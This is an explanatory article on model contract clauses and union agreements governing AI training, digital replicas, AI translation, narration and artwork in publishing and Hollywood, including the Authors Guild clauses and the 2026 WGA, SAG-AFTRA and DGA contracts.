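# Model contract clauses on AI in publishing, screen and voice work

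## What a model AI clause is and how it becomes binding

Since 2023, unions, guilds and trade bodies have written terms on artificial intelligence into the standard contracts of authors, translators, screenwriters, directors, actors and voice performers. They cover whether a company may train AI on a book or script, whether it may copy an actor's face or voice, and when it may use AI for work that a person would otherwise do. Some of these terms are model clauses, which an organisation publishes for others to adopt and which become binding only when they appear in a signed contract. Others are in collective agreements, which a union negotiates with employers and which set minimum terms for everyone working under them.

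Suppose a novelist and an actor each sign a contract in the United States in late 2026. The novelist does not want the publisher to license the book to an AI company, so the novelist's agent asks for a clause reserving all AI rights to the author. The Authors Guild, a professional association of US writers, provides suitable wording in its *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*. But the Guild says only that authors and agents "may request" its clauses and that publishers "are free to adopt them", so this publisher can refuse. The actor takes a part in a major studio's film and does not ask for any AI terms, but some apply anyway because the studio has signed an agreement with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA.

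### Clause by clause, or all at once

A novelist's protection depends on a single negotiation with the publisher, who can accept, rewrite or reject the clause. The contract they sign binds only the two of them. The Authors Guild announced its latest clauses as a menu from which authors can add terms to a contract under negotiation or amend an old one. An amendment also needs the publisher's signature, so a contract from 2015 gains no AI terms until both sides agree to reopen it. Bernoff, in *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts*, expects hybrid publishers, which charge authors part of the cost of publication, to be more open to the clauses. The Australian Society of Authors, which sells its own model contract, acknowledges that some publishers may resist any AI language.

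An author may also sign a clause that the publisher wrote. *AI and book contracts* (Clegg, 2025) quotes a contract in which the author promises not to license the work for generative AI without the publisher's approval, and the publisher promises not to feed the work into AI systems for training. Clegg welcomed this but could not see how it would stop somebody else from using the book without the author's knowledge. It would not, because under the rule of privity a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and an AI developer that copies the book from a pirate site is not a party.

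In a collective agreement, negotiators for the union and the employers settle the terms, and the union's members vote on them. If the members approve, every company that has signed the agreement (a signatory) must give at least those terms to everyone it hires for the work covered. The terms also apply to members who voted against the deal or did not vote. When the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, ratified its 2026 contract, 4,282 members voted in favour and 456 against (WGA, 2026). Screen Daily put the membership at more than 11,000, so most of the members covered by the contract did not vote on it.

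SAG-AFTRA requires its members to work only under a union contract, wherever the work takes place, and applies the same rule to any use of their digital replicas. A producer who wants to hire them therefore has to sign one. The union's 2023 contract requires producers to get consent for a digital replica, but each performer decides alone whether to give it. In its answers to members about the contract, SAG-AFTRA conceded that a producer can refuse to hire a performer who does not consent.

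An individual can also sign a rider, a page of extra terms attached to one person's contract. A sought-after actor might use a rider to get more than the union minimum, and a producer might use one to get permissions that the actor would rather not give. SAG-AFTRA asks members to email the union whenever an employer offers a contract that mentions AI. Wording can move from a rider into a collective agreement. The Green Rider, a set of environmental terms, began as an attachment to British performers' own contracts. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that it is now part of a proposed collective agreement between Equity, the British performers' union, and Pact, the producers' trade body.

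A company's own AI policy can use much the same words as these contracts, but the company writes and can change it without anyone else's agreement. An author or actor who relied on the old version usually has no signed promise to enforce. Publishers began work on their policies early. The Bookseller's *SoA urges vigilance in new AI guidance for authors* noted in 2023 that Pan Macmillan and Bonnier Books UK were both setting up internal groups on AI.

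One-sided changes of this kind prompted the first model clause. The Authors Guild (2023) said that publishers and platforms were adding language to their terms that let them mine books for AI training, sometimes under vague headings such as "research" or "internal purposes". Somers (2023), in *Authors Guild Adds AI Training to Model Book Contract*, linked the concern to Findaway Voices, an audiobook distributor that had partnered with Apple on machine learning. Click-through terms form a contract, but the author can only accept or refuse it. The Guild could offer authors in that position little more than an address for reporting the wording.

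### Copied works, copied people and replacement

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, sound or video. In the learning stage, called AI training, a developer runs a very large body of works through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the material well. The Authors Guild stresses that training involves copying a work many times, and copyright law governs copying. Using a finished model is a separate act. A publicist who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot to get a summary is not training the model, although the chatbot's owner may later train on the pasted text. A contract that bars only training therefore does not stop the publicist from pasting in the manuscript.

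For performers, the central term is the digital replica. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines it as a replica of a performer's voice, likeness, or both, created with digital technology such as AI. An "employment-based" replica is made as part of a job the performer is doing, often through a scan on set. An "independently created" replica is one that a producer builds from existing material without employing the performer to take part. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the employer owns an employment-based replica outright but cannot use it without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

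A synthetic performer is a performer created by generative AI that seems human but isn't recognisable as any particular real person. It can look like a digital replica on screen. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* quotes Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, as saying there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". But a replica is based on an actual union member, whom the producer must pay and whose consent the producer needs, while a synthetic performer has no such person behind it.

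Writers and performers fear different things from AI, so their contracts differ. A novelist's commercial value to a publisher is mostly in the text rather than the face, and in 2023 the Authors Guild said it worried that models trained on books would "inevitably compete" with books by people. Performers fear being copied themselves. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) quotes an open letter, organised by Equity in November 2026, which warned that "lifelike digital replicas can be generated by anyone and made to do anything". The signatories asked a government minister for new legal rights. Contracts alone would not be enough, because many people who could make a replica will never sign a contract with the actor.

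Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), a law firm's briefing for employers, finds the same division in the 2026 Hollywood contracts. The screenwriters concentrated on training and disclosure, the actors on likeness, voice and synthetic performers, and the directors on authority over AI-generated footage. The division is not absolute, since Equity also sought a right of informed consent before anyone trains AI on its members' performances, as EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports. Every group also fears replacement, which can happen without copying any identifiable work or person, as when a publisher orders a machine translation or a producer fills a small part with a synthetic performer.

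### The organisations

The main bodies in publishing are associations that advise and campaign. The Authors Guild had more than 13,000 members in 2023, including novelists, journalists, poets and translators. Its British counterpart, the Society of Authors, represents writers, scriptwriters, illustrators and literary translators, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The Society has written directly to AI developers, which publishing contracts do not bind, to ask for licensing deals. WritersServices (2023) says the Society gives members individual specialist advice and credits it with a minimum terms agreement with many publishers. This older arrangement is closer to collective bargaining than anything the Authors Guild has. In general, though, competition law prevents freelance authors from bargaining as a union does.

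Hollywood has three large unions. The WGA, in its East and West branches, represents film and television writers. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents assistant directors, unit production managers, associate directors and stage managers as well as directors, and had 16,321 members eligible to vote in 2023 (DGA, 2023). SAG-AFTRA has 160,000 members in film, television and video games, according to France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026). All three negotiate their main film and television contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the main studios and streaming services. Advertisers and video game companies bargain separately.

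In Britain, Equity represents performers and Pact represents most film and television production companies. The agreements between them set minimum pay and conditions, according to IBC. Nearly 8,000 Equity members, featured artists and stunt performers, work under the agreements now up for renewal.

### From the first clause to the 2026 agreements

- 1 March 2023: the Authors Guild publishes its first model clause on AI training.
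- 2 May 2023: the WGA goes on strike against the AMPTP companies.
- 1 June 2023: the Authors Guild (2023) announces four more AI clauses. The Society of Authors issues guidance on AI later that month.
- 23 June 2023: the DGA announces that its members have ratified a three-year contract, without a strike.
- 27 September 2023: the writers' strike ends after 148 days. Michigan Public (2023) reports in October that 99% of those voting approved the new contract.
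- 5 December 2023: SAG-AFTRA members ratify their contract, after a strike that ran from July to November.
- 2025: SAG-AFTRA members approve new contracts for commercials. Video game performers approve theirs after an 11-month strike, as Value the Markets' *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly year-long strike* recounts.
- 18 December 2025: Equity closes a non-binding ballot on refusing digital scans. A month later Pact makes an improved offer, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026).
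- 24 April 2026: the WGA announces ratification of its second contract with AI terms.
- 4 June 2026: SAG-AFTRA members ratify theirs.
- 26 June 2026: the DGA (2026) announces ratification, which completes the AMPTP's round with the three unions.
- October 2026: SAG-AFTRA members ratify television animation agreements, as Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, reports.
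- 16 to 30 November 2026: Equity members vote on the Pact offer, which would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the writers and actors settled without striking this time. They also agreed to four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones, which is a long time for wording about AI to stay current. The writers' contract lasts until 1 May 2030, and the actors' lasts until 30 June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

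### In what sense this is bottom-up

These contracts are a bottom-up form of regulation because the people whose work is at stake demand them and often write the first draft, without waiting for a legislature or regulator to act. Before the 2026 talks, SAG-AFTRA held meetings across the country where members described their working conditions. The union's president, Sean Astin, says in SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that these meetings produced "a very long list of proposals". Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, similarly says that members shaped the demands behind the Pact offer and voted on possible industrial action, and that all featured artists and stunt performers could vote on the result for the first time.

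Both accounts come from union leaders praising their own process, and the turnout figures are more mixed. Three-quarters of eligible Equity members took part in the scanning ballot. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that 19.25% of eligible members returned ballots in SAG-AFTRA's ratification vote, so just over one in six voted for the contract. Authors do not vote on whether a publisher must accept a model clause, but each later decides whether to ask for it.

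Some of the wording also comes from other unions' negotiations. Equity sent a delegation to Los Angeles in April 2026, according to The Canary (2026). After the American actors reached their deal, Fleming called it "a clear global minimum standard" in a statement reproduced in Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries*. British performers had no vote on that standard and could not enforce it, because Pact's producers had not signed the American deal and the existing agreement between Equity and Pact still contained no AI protections in June 2026.

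## Who may license a work for AI training

Whether writers can keep their work out of an AI company's training data depends largely on who owns the copyright. A novelist usually keeps it and gives the publisher a licence, so the novelist can hold back the AI rights or sell them for a share of the income. A screenwriter on a studio film usually has no such choice, because the studio owns the script. In 2026 the three Hollywood unions won a right to hear about some training licences and to discuss them with the studios, but the new terms give neither the unions nor their members a veto.

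### Reserving the AI rights in a book

The Authors Guild wants a reservation clause in every trade contract (a contract for a book aimed at general readers). Under this clause, the publisher acquires no right to reproduce, distribute or otherwise use the book, or to create derivative works from it, for training generative AI or for use in "any AI outputs", unless the contract expressly grants an AI right.

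The words about outputs matter because many AI products use a book without training on it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of texts for passages relevant to a user's question and passes them to an already trained model, which uses them to write an answer. The model's internal numbers do not change. If the clause covered only training, a publisher could still license the book to such a service. The clause covers only generative AI, however, so it probably does not apply to a program that only predicts a manuscript's sales.

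The clause also bars the publisher from sublicensing, which means passing on the author's permission to someone else. Sublicensing is the more likely risk, since a publisher has more to gain from selling access to its list than from building a large model. The bar also has some effect on the buyer, even though the buyer is not a party to the contract. A publisher cannot pass on a right it does not hold, so an AI developer that bought a sublicence would get no valid permission and might face a copyright claim.

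The clause opens with "For avoidance of doubt", which reflects the Guild's view that it only confirms what older contracts already meant. The Guild argues that in an ordinary trade deal the author grants an exclusive licence to publish the book and to make other uses connected with publication. In its view, training a model is neither, so the publisher never acquired that right. The wording helps an author who adds the clause in 2026 but has an earlier contract that doesn't mention AI. Without that wording, the publisher could argue that the author needed a new clause because the old contract had granted the right.

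The strength of a publisher's argument that an old contract lets it license a book for AI training depends on the rights the author granted. A right to publish in hardback and paperback hardly extends to training. A grant of all electronic rights, or of rights in any format later invented, gives the publisher a stronger argument. An author negotiating a new contract has little reason to leave unclear who may license the work for training.

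Under an all-rights contract, the publisher owns the full copyright, so it can use the work for AI training if the contract does not mention AI. Many educational and some academic publishers insist on these contracts, although the Guild advises against them. The Guild tells authors who sign one to reserve expressly each AI right they do not want the publisher to exercise. An author who reserves only training rights has probably given the publisher control over retrieval.

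### The exception for internal tools

The reservation clause allows the publisher to use the book in "internal AI-powered tools" in the normal course of its operations, without the author's consent. The Guild's reason is that many publishers already use such tools in marketing, sales and distribution, and an author will probably have to accept them.

When it announced the clauses, the Authors Guild called this exception a "narrow carveout" for routine marketing, advertising and searchability. The contract wording is broader, because it lists those uses after the words "including but not limited to", which makes them only examples. The clause also doesn't define an internal tool. A publisher might rent software from an outside company, restrict it to staff and call it internal, even though every manuscript goes to the supplier's servers. It might also train a model on its whole list to write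 jacket copy. The author would object that the clause reserves training rights. The publisher could reasonably reply that the exception follows the words "provided that" and so limits the reservation.

The Guild warns authors to keep the exception "well-cabined". Another of its model clauses helps by forbidding the publisher to upload the manuscript or the author's personal information to consumer-facing AI systems without written permission. If the author gives permission, the publisher must ensure that other companies do not train on the manuscript, for instance by opting out in the settings.

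That clause does not cover a publisher's internal systems. The Guild advises publishers to use sandboxed models for those, sealed off so that manuscripts do not become training data. But this advice is in the Guild's explanatory notes, not in the clause the publisher signs. An author could close this gap by deleting "but not limited to" and adding a sentence that stops the publisher and its suppliers from training any internal tool on the book.

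### Licensing the rights for a share

For authors who would rather be paid for AI uses of their work than refuse them, the Guild's licensing clause lists these uses and treats each as a subsidiary right, like translation or film. The author and publisher split the income. The author keeps the rights to any use that the parties leave off the list or cross out.

The Guild suggests that the author take 80–90% of the income from a licence that covers training alone. It suggests 50% for retrieval, AI summaries and enhanced editions that let a reader "chat with a book", and 80–90% for conversations with a single character, fan fiction and chats that draw on several of the author's books. Except for training and retrieval, the Guild's list limits these rights to the reader's personal, non-commercial use.

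The Guild holds that the publisher's share should reflect its work. It proposes equal shares where the use resembles permissions that publishers already handle, and a much smaller publisher's share where the publisher acts more like a licensing agent. Training fits the agent's role fairly well, since the publisher mainly supplies a file and collects a fee. It is less clear why the publisher should receive 50% when users chat with one book but only 10–20% when they chat with several. The Guild calls the figures "merely suggestive" and leaves them to negotiation.

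The wording that requires the author's consent to each deal is optional, which an author could easily miss. If the author grants the training right without it, the publisher can license the book to any developer it chooses. If the wording is included, the publisher must first obtain the author's written consent and give at least fifteen business days' notice of the proposed terms. The author must not unreasonably delay the decision, but the clause does not require a good reason for refusing. Contracts often bar a party from unreasonably withholding consent, which would put the author in a much weaker position.

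An exclusive training licence would prevent the author from selling the same right to a second developer. The Guild offers wording that makes some or all of the rights non-exclusive, and another option that requires the author's written approval for any exclusive deal.

The Guild gives two reasons for licensing. One is income, since it expects AI-written books to crowd the market and reduce what each book can earn. The other is to establish that AI companies need permission and must pay. The Guild says companies are already building products on authors' works and identities simply because the underlying models make this possible.

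### What the author actually receives

The percentage can matter less than how the publisher accounts for the money. A publisher that has paid an advance keeps the author's royalties until they add up to that amount, and the Guild notes that licensing income would normally count towards it too. Under the Guild's optional wording, the publisher must pay the author's share of AI income within thirty days of receiving it. The publisher may not keep any of that share to recover the advance on this book, or set it against the author's other earnings under the contract.

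In a hypothetical example, a publisher paid an author a $20,000 advance and receives $5,000 for licensing the book for training. In the cases where the book has not earned out, royalties have covered $14,000 of the advance and $6,000 remains to be earned out.

| Position of the book | Author's share 50% | Author's share 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Earned out | $2,500 in cash | $4,250 in cash |
| Not earned out, ordinary accounting | No cash; $3,500 of the advance remains | No cash; $1,750 of the advance remains |
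| Not earned out, Guild's payment wording | $2,500 in cash; $6,000 remains | $4,250 in cash; $6,000 remains |

Under ordinary accounting the credit still has some value, because the author will start to receive royalties sooner if the book keeps selling. If an older book has nearly stopped selling, the credit may never earn its author any money. Its author would do better with 50% under the Guild's payment wording than with 85% under ordinary accounting. The Guild also suggests that the publisher could instead pay a larger advance to reflect the value of the AI rights.

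### The HarperCollins and Wiley deals

HarperCollins put an offer of this kind to some of its authors in 2024. According to Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company* (2024), an AFP report, the developer offered $2,500 per selected book to use it for training for up to three years. The deal covered certain nonfiction titles from the publisher's backlist of older books, and authors could opt in or decline. HarperCollins said the agreement included "clear guardrails" on what the model could produce.

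The opt-in gave these authors much the same power as the Guild's consent wording. It is also weak evidence for the Guild's view that older publishing contracts do not include training, since a publisher confident that it held the right would have had less need to ask. But HarperCollins may have asked only to avoid a quarrel with its authors.

AFP gave one price per book and did not report how author and publisher would divide the money. If $2,500 was the author's half of a larger fee, it matches the 50% column in the example above. If it was the whole fee, an author on 50% would receive $1,250 and one on 85% would receive $2,125. Spread over three years, $2,500 is about $833 a year. The writer Daniel Kibblesmith declined the offer, saying he would accept only enough money that he would no longer need to work, "since that's the ultimate goal of this technology".

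Giada Pistilli, then head of ethics at the AI platform Hugging Face, told AFP that such deals were a step forward because publishers were being paid, but she regretted that they left authors little room to negotiate. An author with the Guild's consent clause would have the same difficulty if a developer offered one price for thousands of books. The author could refuse, but would have little leverage because the developer could easily do without one title.

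When the three-year licence ends, the developer cannot simply remove one book's influence from a trained model. The contract therefore needs to specify whether the developer must stop selling models it trained on the book during the term, or only stop using the book to train new ones. The Guild's table of rights and shares has no entry for the length of a licence, so an author would have to raise this separately.

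In a larger deal, the academic publisher Wiley gave a technology company access to previously published academic and professional books for training, for $23 million, Fortune reported. The Guild finds that some academic publishers insist on all-rights contracts. An author who signed one without reserving AI rights would have no contractual power to refuse a deal like Wiley's, and no claim to a share of the proceeds unless the contract provided for one.

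AI companies have reasons to pay for licences. AFP reported that they were starting to run out of new material. Julien Chouraqui, legal director of the French publishers' union SNE, said that pirated copies from the web create legal problems and contain unreliable text. A publisher can supply both reliable text and permission to use it.

### Collective licensing in Britain

The Copyright Licensing Agency, a collective licensing body, sells organisations permission to copy from a large range of books and journals. In April 2025 it announced that it was developing a generative AI training licence with the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which pays authors, and Publishers' Licensing Services, which pays publishers. The Society of Authors does not sell training licences for its members' books.

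A collective licence saves a developer from negotiating with thousands of rightsholders, and it can bring money to authors whose books no developer would license individually. In exchange, an author gives up the chance to bargain over the price of a particular book. The reservation clause is still useful because an author who has kept the training right is in a stronger position to decide whether to join the scheme and to claim the income.

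### What the Hollywood studios must disclose

Screenwriters objected to AI training from the start. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) distinguishes this objection from their fear that studios would use AI to write first drafts and hire writers only for cheaper revisions. Fortune (2023) reported that the contract that ended the 2023 strike dealt with AI-written drafts but did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned. The WGA left that question to the courts, and a clause preserved the writers' right to assert claims over it. The two sides also agreed to meet at least twice a year.

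The memorandum that the WGA (2026) signed with the AMPTP adds a requirement that a company notify the union in writing if it grants certain licences to train AI on "literary material covered by this Agreement". If the union asks, the company must meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements.

The duty applies only if the licence meets every condition in the memorandum. The table lists each condition with an arrangement that would appear not to meet it.

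| Condition | What would fall outside it |
|---|---|
| The company grants a licence | A studio trains its own model on scripts it owns |
| The licensee is a "non-affiliated third party" | A studio lets a sister company train on the scripts |
| The licence provides for payment to the company | A studio gives a developer free access as part of a trial |
| The licence covers training | A finished model retrieves passages from the scripts without training on them |
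| The AI system is public-facing and commercially available | A supplier builds a private model for the studio's own staff |
| The purpose is to create new outputs | A developer uses the scripts only to build a system for indexing films |

Some of these limits are open to dispute. If a developer paid in shares or computing time, the union could reasonably argue that this was compensation. Training within the studio is the clearest gap, and probably the most important for writers, because a studio could use the resulting model to develop its own scripts. The union may still learn about such training at the twice-yearly meetings, where the companies must discuss their "use and intended use" of generative AI in developing and producing films. But the union has to request these meetings, and the companies don't have to give it written notice each time they train a model.

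It is also unclear which works require notice. The WGA's summary includes both scripts and "the produced projects based on those scripts", as does *Know Your Rights*, its guide for members. But the memorandum mentions only literary material, and the summary says that the memorandum prevails if the two differ. A studio that licensed finished films without their scripts could therefore argue that it owed the WGA no notice.

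It is also unclear whether the duty to notify the union covers older scripts. For scripts by employed writers, the memorandum applies its terms on minimum pay and "rights in material" only if the writer was hired on or after 2 May 2026. The union could argue that the duty to notify it falls under neither category. The question matters because a studio's back catalogue probably makes up most of what it could license.

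The Association of Talent Agents says the actors' version has nearly the same conditions but covers performances in the picture or soundtrack. A studio that licensed finished films would therefore have to notify SAG-AFTRA even if it disputed its duty to notify the WGA. The Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios* describes a duty to notify the directors' union when an employer decides to license a director's work for training. Jackson Lewis adds that the directors' term concerns commercial AI systems.

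News reports have made these duties sound stronger than they are in the WGA memorandum. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* said that a studio must meet the WGA if it "plans to license" writers' work and that the union could negotiate compensation. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* described an obligation to "bargain" over any pay for directors, and called it consistent with the other unions' terms. Under the relevant paragraph of the WGA memorandum, the duty arises when the company *grants* a licence, and the company must "discuss" payment. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require the company to wait for the meeting before signing, so the union might first hear of a licence after it has become binding.

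Even then, the notice goes to the union, not to individual writers. The memorandum does not specify what the notice must contain, so the union may have to ask which scripts the licence covers and what the developer paid. Confidentiality could prevent it from telling members the price. The WGA preserved its rights under federal labour law, including the right to seek information it needs to enforce the AI terms, which gives it another way to press for details. The companies preserved their own rights under the same law.

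### Why the studios would not set a price

The unions did not get a fixed share of licensing income. People with knowledge of the writers' talks told TheWrap that the AMPTP refused to set any payment because no studio was about to launch a licensing partnership. The recent collapse of Disney's partnership with OpenAI, after OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora, played a part. Two months later, TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* cited insiders who gave much the same account of the directors' negotiations, saying that the studios had not yet earned tangible revenue from AI licensing and did not want to bargain over hypothetical deals.

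This is a reasonable objection to a fixed fee, since nobody could say what a script or performance was worth to an AI developer. It is a weaker objection to a percentage, because studios that agreed to pay writers a share of licensing income would owe nothing if they never sold a licence. The studios may also have resisted because an agreed percentage would constrain future deals and give every union a starting figure for its own negotiations.

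The studios had already asked for delay in 2023, when they said it was too early to tackle AI and preferred to wait until 2026, according to Fortune. The new contracts run until 2030, so a studio could sign several licences before the unions can reopen the main agreements. Until then, the unions can ask for a share each time they receive a notice, but the studios have not promised to pay one.

The WGA has not conceded that studios may license scripts for training. It says the new contract preserves all the protections it negotiated in 2023, which would include the right to assert claims over training. A studio might respond that a duty to report licences makes sense only if the studio is free to grant them. The union's best answer is that the new paragraph covers notice and discussion and leaves the 2023 reservation of that right in place.

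## Limits on AI in editing, translating, narrating and illustrating books

A clause that covers only AI training would not stop a publisher from using AI to translate or narrate a book or to generate its cover. Since June 2023, the Authors Guild has offered clauses that require the author's consent for all three uses. In 2026 it added limits on how editors may use AI with a manuscript. Its clauses also require authors to disclose any AI-generated text and keep it to a small share of the book.

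### Consent to AI translation, narration and artwork

Each of the Authors Guild's consent clauses has an exception for minor or assisted uses of AI.

| Use of AI | What the publisher needs | What the publisher may allow without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook narration | The author's prior written consent | Corrections and "other non-substantial uses" |
| Translation | The author's prior written consent | A human translator using AI as a tool, if the translation "substantially comprises human creation" and the translator controls, reviews and approves each word |
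| Cover and interior art | The author's prior express approval, which need not be in writing | A human designer using AI as a tool, if the designer controls the final artwork and it substantially comprises human creation |

The narration and translation clauses matter only when the author grants those rights to the publisher. Publishers often sell translation rights on to a foreign publisher, so the translation clause says the publisher may not "permit or cause" an AI translation. To comply, the original publisher has to put the same restriction in its contract with the foreign publisher, which has no contract with the author. The artwork clause restricts only the original publisher's use of AI images, so it probably doesn't cover an AI-generated cover on the foreign edition.

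The Guild has loosened two of the clauses since it first published them. The audiobook clause in Authors Guild (2023) had no exception for corrections. The current one lets a producer fix a mispronounced name without calling the narrator back. The clause doesn't define "non-substantial", so it is less clear whether a producer could regenerate a whole page in an imitation of the narrator's voice after a late change to the text. The 2023 artwork clause also covered "design, and other visual elements". The current one mentions only images and artwork, so a publisher can probably use AI for page layout without approval.

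### The corrected draft and the retouched image

Suppose a publisher runs an 80,000-word novel through translation software and pays a translator to correct the result. The translator reads every word, changes 16,000 of them and approves the rest. That meets the requirement to review and approve each word, and perhaps the requirement of control. But four-fifths of the wording comes from the software, so the translation hardly "substantially comprises human creation". On an ordinary reading, the publisher needs the author's consent.

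In an experiment in Vienna, the linguist Waltraud Kolb found that translators working from a machine draft stay closer to its literal wording and use poorer language, according to a summary by Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, a French defence ministry library service. Not every experiment finds such a loss, but Kolb's result is some evidence against an argument the publisher could make, that a translator who leaves a word unchanged has chosen it freely.

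The terms translators prefer could help the publisher here. CEATL, the European council of literary translators' associations, objects to calling this work "post-editing". In a survey letter of January 2026, it argued that a machine does not produce a literary translation, and that "reworking" or "adaptation" better describes what the human does. If so, a heavily reworked draft is easier to count as human creation. A translator who rewrote most of the 80,000 words would probably satisfy the clause.

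The translator's contract may differ from the author's on this point. Under the Authors Guild's *Translator Book Contract*, a publisher cannot require a translator to work from AI-generated text. Translators must disclose any such text in what they deliver and keep it to a suggested 5%. A lightly corrected AI draft would far exceed that limit. Even if the publisher and translator agreed to drop the limit, the publisher would still need the novelist's consent under the translation clause.

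Artwork is harder to judge because nobody can measure the human share of a picture. A designer who generates a lighthouse, adjusts its colours and adds the title controls the final cover, but most of the picture is generated, so the publisher should ask for approval. A designer who paints the lighthouse and uses AI to extend the sky can more easily claim the exception. A collage of generated pieces arranged by hand might or might not qualify. The clause also has no exception for ignorance, so it still applies when a publisher unknowingly buys and uses a generated stock image.

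An author can avoid much of this argument by adding a sentence about method, such as one requiring the translator to work from the original text and not from a machine draft.

### Uploading and editing the manuscript

On 16 April 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) responded to reports that publishing staff were putting manuscripts and authors' personal information into consumer chatbots, without asking the authors, to get summaries, assessments and marketing copy. eBooks Depository (2026), a blog, traces the statement to an article in The Bookseller about editors doing this. According to the blog, Umair Kazi, the Guild's policy director, also complained that publishers were adding standard terms that let them use AI "in their regular practice" without saying what that covered.

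The Guild responded with the clause requiring written permission for such uploads, but it can't cover every reported case. An editor who asks a chatbot to assess a submission usually does so before the publisher has offered a contract, so the author has no clause to rely on. The publishing contract also doesn't bind an agent who uploads a manuscript, so the author would need a similar promise in the agency agreement. Without one, the author must rely on copyright or privacy law, which the Guild says such an upload "may" violate.

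The April statement also proposed that the publisher promise not to edit with AI, except for basic spelling and grammar checks, and guarantee that AI had not created any change it proposed to the text or art. The clause now on the Guild's website is weaker. It only forbids the publisher to "substantially edit" with AI, and it omits the guarantee about proposed changes.

The difference matters in ordinary line editing. Suppose an editor pastes one awkward paragraph into an approved AI system and sends the author the rewritten version as a suggestion. This breaks the publisher's promise under the April wording but probably not under the current wording, because one paragraph is not a substantial edit of a novel. Yet a few dozen such suggestions would add a good deal of AI-generated text, which the Guild says it wants to keep out of authors' work. An author who cares about this would do better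 to ask for the April version.

### What the author promises

Under the Guild's clause on authors, a publisher may not make an author use generative AI or work from AI-generated text. The author, in turn, must disclose any AI-generated text in the submitted manuscript and keep it within a cap. The contract offers two options for the cap: 5% of the manuscript or a "de minimis" amount, meaning one too small to matter. In an 80,000-word novel, 5% is 4,000 words, about the length of a chapter. An author who includes 200 generated words is within that limit but must still disclose them.

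Publishing contracts have long required authors to promise that their work is original. The Authors Guild says its clause makes clear that "original to the author" means that the author, not AI, wrote the text. But the clause doesn't define AI-generated text. An author who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes every sentence seems to comply, but one who generates a paragraph and rewrites half of it has no obvious way to count how many words are AI-generated.

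A cap on quantity also doesn't address accuracy. In May 2026 the New York Times found quotations invented by AI in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Rosenbaum had acknowledged using language models as a resource. A few false quotations could make up well under 5% of a book and still do more damage than an AI-generated description of the weather.

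Publishers also have a commercial reason to want these promises. To Vima notes that AI-generated text cannot be copyrighted. A publisher that pays for exclusive rights to such text therefore cannot use copyright to stop a rival from copying it.

Some publishers demand more than the Guild suggests. The German publisher C.H. Beck has asked its academic authors to sign an amendment promising that AI has neither created nor processed the version they deliver, "in whole or in part", as quoted by ZBW (2025), a German economics library. Its examples of processing include translations and summaries. A scholar who used AI to translate an abstract would break the promise, although the abstract would fit easily within the Guild's 5%.

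Scholars protested in a paper published through idw, a German science news service, that the Beck terms rule out some obvious working methods and leave others so legally uncertain that authors could not reasonably use them. Verfassungsblog's *Warum ich den KI-Vertragsergänzungen des Beck-Verlags nicht zustimme* (2025) advised academics not to sign. Another German academic publisher, transcript Verlag, sounds more welcoming. It writes in its AI policy that AI gives authors new creative tools and lets publishers work more efficiently, though it also acknowledges the technology's ambivalences.

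### Two cancelled novels

In March 2026 Hachette Book Group cancelled the US edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Ballard had first published the book independently. Hachette then released it in Britain, where it sold 1,800 print copies before the publisher withdrew it, Futurism reported. Wall (2026) reports in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that Hachette acted after the New York Times approached it with what the newspaper presented as evidence of AI text. Ballard denied using AI and said that an acquaintance who edited the book had used it.

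Ballard's contract is not public, so we can't tell which term, if any, allowed Hachette to cancel. Hachette says it requires submissions to be original to their authors and asks authors to disclose whether they use AI while writing, as quoted by countercraft in *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*. The requirement sounds like the usual promise of originality, but the disclosure request might be a contract term or only a question that editors ask.

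The Guild's clause would have been hard on an author in the position Ballard describes, because it applies to AI-generated text in the submitted manuscript no matter who put it there, even if the author did not know. A careful author would ask to limit the promise to AI-generated text they know about, and would get a similar promise from any freelance editor.

Hachette's handling of the dispute also drew criticism from the blogger McIllroy, who wrote that it had cancelled Ballard "without a chance to defend herself" (quoted in Publishers Weekly, 2026). The Guild's clause on authors' use of AI sets out no procedure for an accusation and no penalty for a breach, so both depend on the rest of the contract. The Guild's translator contract, by contrast, requires a publisher that finds a translation unacceptable to give written reasons and allow 30 days for revision. A similar requirement for suspected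 AI text would give the author time to produce drafts and notes.

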